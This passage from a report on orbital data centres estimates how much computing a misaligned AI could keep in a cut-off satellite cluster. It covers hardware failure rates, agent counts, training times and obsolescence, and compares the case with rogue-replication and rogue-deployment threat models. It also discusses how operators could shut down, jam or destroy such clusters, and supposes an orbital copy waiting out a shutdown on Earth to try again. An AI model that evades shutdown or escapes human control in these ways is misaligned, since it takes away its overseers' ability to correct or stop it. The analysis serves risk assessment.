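| Common-cause loss of the whole cluster | 0.1% to 1% a year | 22% to 20% |

Of these inputs, the module failure rate affects average capacity most and the common-cause failure rate affects it least. But the common-cause rate has the largest effect on the risk of total loss, and varying it over the same range raises that risk from 1 to almost 10 per cent over ten years. Repair matters more than any of these inputs, since reliable robots with a full ten-year store of spare parts could keep nearly all the computing running. For a serviced cluster, Turyshev lists the rate of failed robot jobs and the loss of whole nodes among the most important factors.

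The evidence conflicts on several of these inputs. Staff on the Blue Waters supercomputer replaced 0.36 per cent of its GPUs a year, and Microsoft's undersea servers failed at 0.3 per cent a year, both far below Turyshev's figure of 12 per cent and Forethought's of 9. But storage may fail more often than the 3 per cent of modules a year that Turyshev assumes, since nine of the 20 drives in HPE's first computer on the space station reportedly failed in 1.8 years.

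Whole satellites have survived better than Turyshev's targets require. The curve that Hiriart and colleagues fitted to low-orbit satellites gives 94 per cent survival after ten years, while Turyshev's target failure rates of 1 to 3 per cent a year would give 74 to 90 per cent. However, most of the satellites Hiriart and colleagues studied carried sturdier electronics. Turyshev also expects one radiator puncture or panel failure across the whole cluster in ten years. Data from the space station's hull imply 1.5 to 3.4 leaks in the same period, unless the coolant tubes are tougher than the two weaker hull sections.

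GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported that the space station's replacement units, which are parts designed to be replaced in orbit, had failed less often than their manufacturers predicted. It warned that NASA could buy too many spares if it kept giving those predictions the same weight as actual performance.

The low rates come mostly from mature designs or from computers in gentle conditions, and a first computing cluster would have neither advantage. Turyshev's module rate therefore seems a sensible basis for planning such a cluster, though it is probably too high for modules that survive their first year or two.

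Better estimates of the failure rate will require a large fleet. Ten nodes would have to run for 30 years without a loss to show with 95 per cent confidence that nodes fail at less than 1 per cent a year. A fleet of 1,000 could provide the same evidence in less than four months, though a test that short would provide no evidence about wear-out.

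## How much computing a misaligned AI would need off Earth

An unserviced 1 MW cluster would have roughly 220 kW of computing power left after ten years. Whether that is enough for a misaligned AI depends on what it needs to do. It could stay in existence with one running copy, or with a stored copy and a machine that can start it. Doing the work of a large organization would take hundreds or thousands of copies running at once. Keeping pace with AI on Earth would take computing that grows several-fold a year, which no cut-off cluster can provide.

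### Staying in existence

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned during training. Developers do not publish the sizes of the leading closed models, but anyone can inspect an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses Kimi K2.6 in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch's index in May 2026. It has a trillion weights, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each.

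An accelerator's memory must also hold the context, a record of everything the model has read and written in a session. For Kimi K2.6, the context takes about 35 kB per token, so a long session of 128,000 tokens needs 4.5 GB.

The GPUs in NVIDIA's GB300 system and its newer Rubin GPUs each have 288 GB of memory. Two of them can hold the model Kimi K2.6 with room for about 16 long sessions. A 5 kW computer module can power two Rubins, so each of the 200 modules in Turyshev's 1 MW cluster could run a copy. A model ten times as large would need 18 GPUs and about 45 kW, which is well within the capacity of one 72-GPU satellite.

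A stored copy needs no accelerator until something restarts it, and 500 GB fits on one ordinary solid-state drive. The drives in HPE's first computer on the space station failed at 28 per cent a year. Even at that rate, about 26 of the 700 storage modules in Turyshev's cluster would still work after ten years. A working computer would have to scrub the copies for errors regularly, and a restart would need power, cooling and two working accelerators with a fast link between them.

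Independent chip failures are therefore unlikely to destroy the AI within ten years, but a common-cause failure that disabled every satellite could do so at any time.

### Doing the work of a large organization

A group of accelerators loads a model's weights once and can then run many sessions at once, because only the context differs between them. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session. Such a session runs 168 hours a week, as many hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs.

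A benchmark called AA-AgentPerf measures how many coding agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports a result of 57.5 agents per GB300 GPU with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open-weight model. At that rate:

- a satellite with 72 GPUs runs 72 × 57.5 = 4,140 agents
- a 1 MW cluster with 400 GPUs, at 2.5 kW each with their supporting chips, runs 400 × 57.5 = 23,000 agents

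Mujtaba also gives 61,400 agents per megawatt, but that would leave only 0.94 kW for each GPU and its share of the processors and switches. That seems too low, so 23,000 is the safer estimate.

Memory gives a rough check on the figure for one satellite. A 72-GPU GB300 system has 20.7 TB of memory, enough for the weights of Kimi K2.6 and about 4,500 sessions of 128,000 tokens. Speed can limit the number of sessions much more. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 systems sold by the end of 2025 could write 500 million tokens a second if every request came with 128,000 tokens of new input. That is about 10,400 tokens a second per system, enough for 300 sessions at 35 tokens a second each. With 8,000 tokens of input, a GB200 system could serve about 11,000 such sessions. An agent on a long task can keep its context in memory and read only what is new, so the benchmark result is more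 relevant than the figure of 300.

The Rubin GPUs planned for SpaceX's satellites should run more agents. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports NVIDIA's measurement that a Rubin system produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as a GB300 system on agent work. Rubin's peak 4-bit speed is only about 3.3 times as high as the GB300's, so most of that gain must come from faster memory, better software and the choice of test conditions. Several times 23,000 agents is plausible, but multiplying 23,000 by 30 would be rash.

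The most capable models need far more hardware per agent than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li and Bye estimate that the accelerators produced from 2025 to 2027 could match the working hours of 8 billion people if they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 140 to 700 million people if they ran the most capable models. That is 11 to 57 times fewer, and it works out to about one to five agents per GPU for the most capable models.

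| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Top-tier models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on one 72-GPU satellite | 4,140 | 72 to 360 |
| Equivalent full-time workers | 17,000 | 300 to 1,500 |
| Agents on a 1 MW cluster | 23,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Equivalent full-time workers | 97,000 | 1,700 to 8,400 |
| Computing power for the hours of 10,000 workers | About 105 kW | 1.2 to 6 MW |

One satellite running an efficient model could supply as many working hours as a company of 10,000 people, but matching that with a top-tier model would take more than Turyshev's whole cluster.

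Measuring AI work in hours is generous, because the quality of the work varies. When Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so thousands of them are worse at catching each other's mistakes than thousands of different people would be. However, agents can work much faster than people and need no training or management in the usual sense.

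The agents could do only work that can be done entirely on a computer, such as writing software, designing parts or planning repairs. They could not make a new chip. Their work would affect Earth only through the satellites' radio and laser links.

### Training a new model on 1 MW

An AI that wanted to become more capable might train a successor. The time this takes is

time = operations / (chips × speed × utilization)

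Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, and utilization is the share of that speed the training software achieves. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If the cluster has 400 of them and utilization is 40 per cent, an assumption in line with large training runs on Earth, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ / (400 × 17.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 3.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 410 days

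With 400 GPUs from the older GB200 system, at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same run takes four years.

These times assume that nothing breaks. If a cluster loses 15 per cent of its remaining computing each year, as it would without repair at Turyshev's failure rates for modules and whole satellites, the Rubin run takes 15 months and the GB200 run takes six years. Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would take the unserviced Rubin cluster more than 12 years and leave no capacity for anything else during that time. Because of the yearly losses, the cluster could never complete more than about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

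Links between satellites could slow the training further. Forethought expects orbital data centres to run existing models and doubts that they can train frontier models, at least early on, because the satellites would have to exchange results at every step. The problem should be smaller for a 1 MW cluster, because each step takes longer. If the successor has a trillion weights and training takes 100,000 steps, each step lasts about six minutes. With a standard method of combining results, each of the ten satellites has to send about 3.6 TB per step. That takes half a minute over a link of 1 terabit per second, the low end of what Google hopes to achieve, and almost five minutes at 0.1 terabits per second, the upper end for today's commercial links. Slow links could therefore nearly double the training time but would not rule out training.

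### How fixed hardware falls behind

The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* estimated its computing power at 946 MW. A 946 MW cluster of GB200 GPUs would take about a day and a half to do the training run that takes a 1 MW cluster of them four years.

The gap widens every year. Turyshev treats obsolescence as a second kind of failure rate. In his formula for the total computing a cluster delivers, he adds *g*, the rate at which the best new hardware improves in performance per watt, to the loss rate λ. Measured against that new hardware, the total over *T* years is

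*E* = *U* × *P* × (1 − e^(−(λ + *g*)*T*)) / (λ + *g*)

*P* is the computing power at the start and *U* is the share of it that does useful work. Forethought says that new chips deliver 5 to 10 times the performance per watt every few years. A fivefold gain in four years makes *g* about 0.4. With λ at 0.15 and *U* at 1, an unserviced 1 MW cluster delivers 5.2 megawatt-years in its first ten years, but these are equivalent to only 1.8 megawatt-years on whatever chips are newest at the time, and 1.7 of those 1.8 come in the first five years. This is why Turyshev plans to replace computer modules every three to five years even if they still work.

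His formula covers only efficiency. An AI trying to keep pace would also have to match the growing number of chips on Earth. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts more recent growth at 2.6-fold a year for raw computing and 4.6-fold for the capacity to run agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so supply may now be growing a little more slowly.

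The table applies the same exponential decline to an unserviced cluster and sets each value at 100 per cent on the day deliveries stop.

| Years since then | Computing left | Compared with new chips on the original power | Compared with all AI computing on Earth, growing 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 58% | 33% |
| 3 | 64% | 19% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 47% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 22% | 0.4% | 0.002% |

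The last entry is probably too low, because it assumes that computing on Earth grows 14,000-fold in ten years. But even if growth were much slower, the cluster's computing power would soon be very small compared with Earth's. Robots that kept every chip working would raise the five-year figure in the last column only from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent.

A much larger start would not help for long either. Forethought describes a slow scenario with about 4 GW of computing in orbit in 2031 and a fast one with up to 100 GW by the end of 2030. By then, data centres on Earth might also have added about 100 GW, so an AI that controlled all 100 GW in orbit would begin roughly level with those data centres. Three years after deliveries stopped, it would have about 4 per cent as much computing as Earth. This calculation assumes that the conflict does not interrupt chip production on Earth, and the first months,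 when the two sides were nearly equal, could still be very dangerous.

### Better algorithms on old chips

Software can keep improving after the hardware stops improving. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's September 2026 study *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* puts the typical fall at about 13-fold.

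An old chip gets only part of this benefit, because newer chips and price cuts account for some of the fall. If they account for a factor of three, which is only a guess, software accounts for the remaining 4.3. An unserviced cluster loses 14 per cent of its computing in a year, so it could run 4.3 × 0.86 = 3.7 times as many agents of the same ability as the year before. Progress like this would more than make up for the failing chips if the AI's aim were to stay in existence or do an organization's work.

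A cut-off AI would have a much harder time making such progress than the AI industry does. Researchers on Earth test new methods on enormous amounts of hardware, while the AI would have to take computing power from the cluster's other work for every experiment. Many of the gains also depend on new hardware. The H100, for example, has no circuits for the 4-bit arithmetic that newer GPUs use to run large models quickly.

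If the AI could still receive data from Earth, it could use published methods and models. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But a more efficient model usually has different weights, produced by its own training run. A misaligned AI that handed its work to one would have to make sure that the new model shared its goals, which is the same problem its developers had failed to solve.

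Better algorithms do not help the AI catch up, because AI systems on Earth can use them too. If each chip did twice as much work on both sides, the ratio in the table's last column would stay the same. The AI would narrow the gap only if it found better methods and kept them to itself, and it would have a small and shrinking share of the world's computing to find them with.

### Whether independent computing matters

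Debate about AIs that run outside human control has mostly concerned computers on Earth. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no decisive barrier to AI agents escaping control and multiplying until they can do the work of thousands or millions of people. Counting only hours of work, a 1 MW cluster running an efficient model would fall within that range.

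On Earth, rogue agents could in principle keep adding hardware, and METR's concern depends largely on that growth. A cluster in orbit can only shrink once people stop supplying it, so METR's conclusion applies to it only while deliveries continue.

A more modest position is that people might find it difficult to shut down every rogue AI, but that such AIs probably could not compete with large companies. The world could deny them most new accelerators, and would probably handle the supply more carefully over time. But even 5 per cent of all accelerators would be a lot by the standards of orbital computing. Epoch AI counts 3.4 million GPUs in the GB200 and GB300 systems sold by the end of 2025, and says they make up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing. On that basis, 5 per cent would be equivalent to 425,000 of these GPUs, which would draw about 1 GW, as much as a thousand of Turyshev's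 clusters.

Other researchers worry more about AI that never leaves its developer's computers. In *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, distinguishes between a model running without safeguards on outside hardware and one doing so inside the company that built it. An AI inside the largest data centre could have a thousand times the computing power of a 1 MW cluster, along with technicians and a steady supply of new chips. It could also influence the research that produces the next model.

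This second concern is better supported, because a 1 MW cluster needs roughly 4 to 7 tonnes of cargo a year even without upgrades, and the chip factories and launch sites are on Earth. An AI would keep receiving that cargo while people trusted it but not after openly breaking with them, so how long its computers in orbit lasted would depend largely on its influence on Earth.

Independent computing could still matter as a fallback. If people shut down a misaligned AI everywhere on Earth, a copy in orbit could wait and try again, or exploit a mistake by people who had stopped watching it. The copy would need only one working module and a link that somebody on Earth still answered, even if its computing power had fallen behind what was available on Earth.

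### Harder to steal from, easier to destroy

Forethought concludes that an orbital data centre would be substantially harder to steal data from than one on Earth, but easier to destroy. Nobody works on site, so there are no insiders to bribe and no ports where a visitor could plug in a drive, though the ground stations and factories remain weak points. It would be easier to destroy because everyone can see where a satellite is, and several countries have weapons that can reach one.

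Forethought does not discuss misaligned AI, and its conclusions partly reverse if the AI itself is the threat. Having no visitors protects a model from thieves, but it also means nobody can walk in and switch the model off. Operators would depend on commands from the ground, which work only if the satellite's control electronics still execute them. Turyshev wants every orbital data centre to accept emergency commands over a slow link that is physically independent of its main one. He proposes this for ordinary faults, but such a link could also let operators cut power to the accelerators, provided the AI could not control the circuits behind it.

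Forethought estimates that an interceptor to destroy a satellite costs tens of millions of dollars, while a replacement satellite costs a few million. Each hit also scatters debris that threatens the attacker's own satellites. Forethought therefore concludes that the defender of a large constellation has an advantage, since it can launch replacements in batches, but an AI cut off from Earth could not launch any. Destroying ten satellites, the number in Turyshev's 1 MW cluster, might take hundreds of millions of dollars in interceptors, which a government could afford. Destroying ten thousand would take hundreds of billions and leave low orbit full of debris.

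Jamming creates no debris, and although it would not stop an AI from computing, it could reduce the AI's influence on Earth while the hardware aged. Forethought reports that in 2026, Iranian jamming and false navigation signals cut off more than 80 per cent of Starlink's data traffic in the affected areas. SpaceX then changed its software, which reduced the loss to around 10 per cent in some of those areas. Laser links are much harder to jam, so people would also have to switch off the ground stations that receive them.
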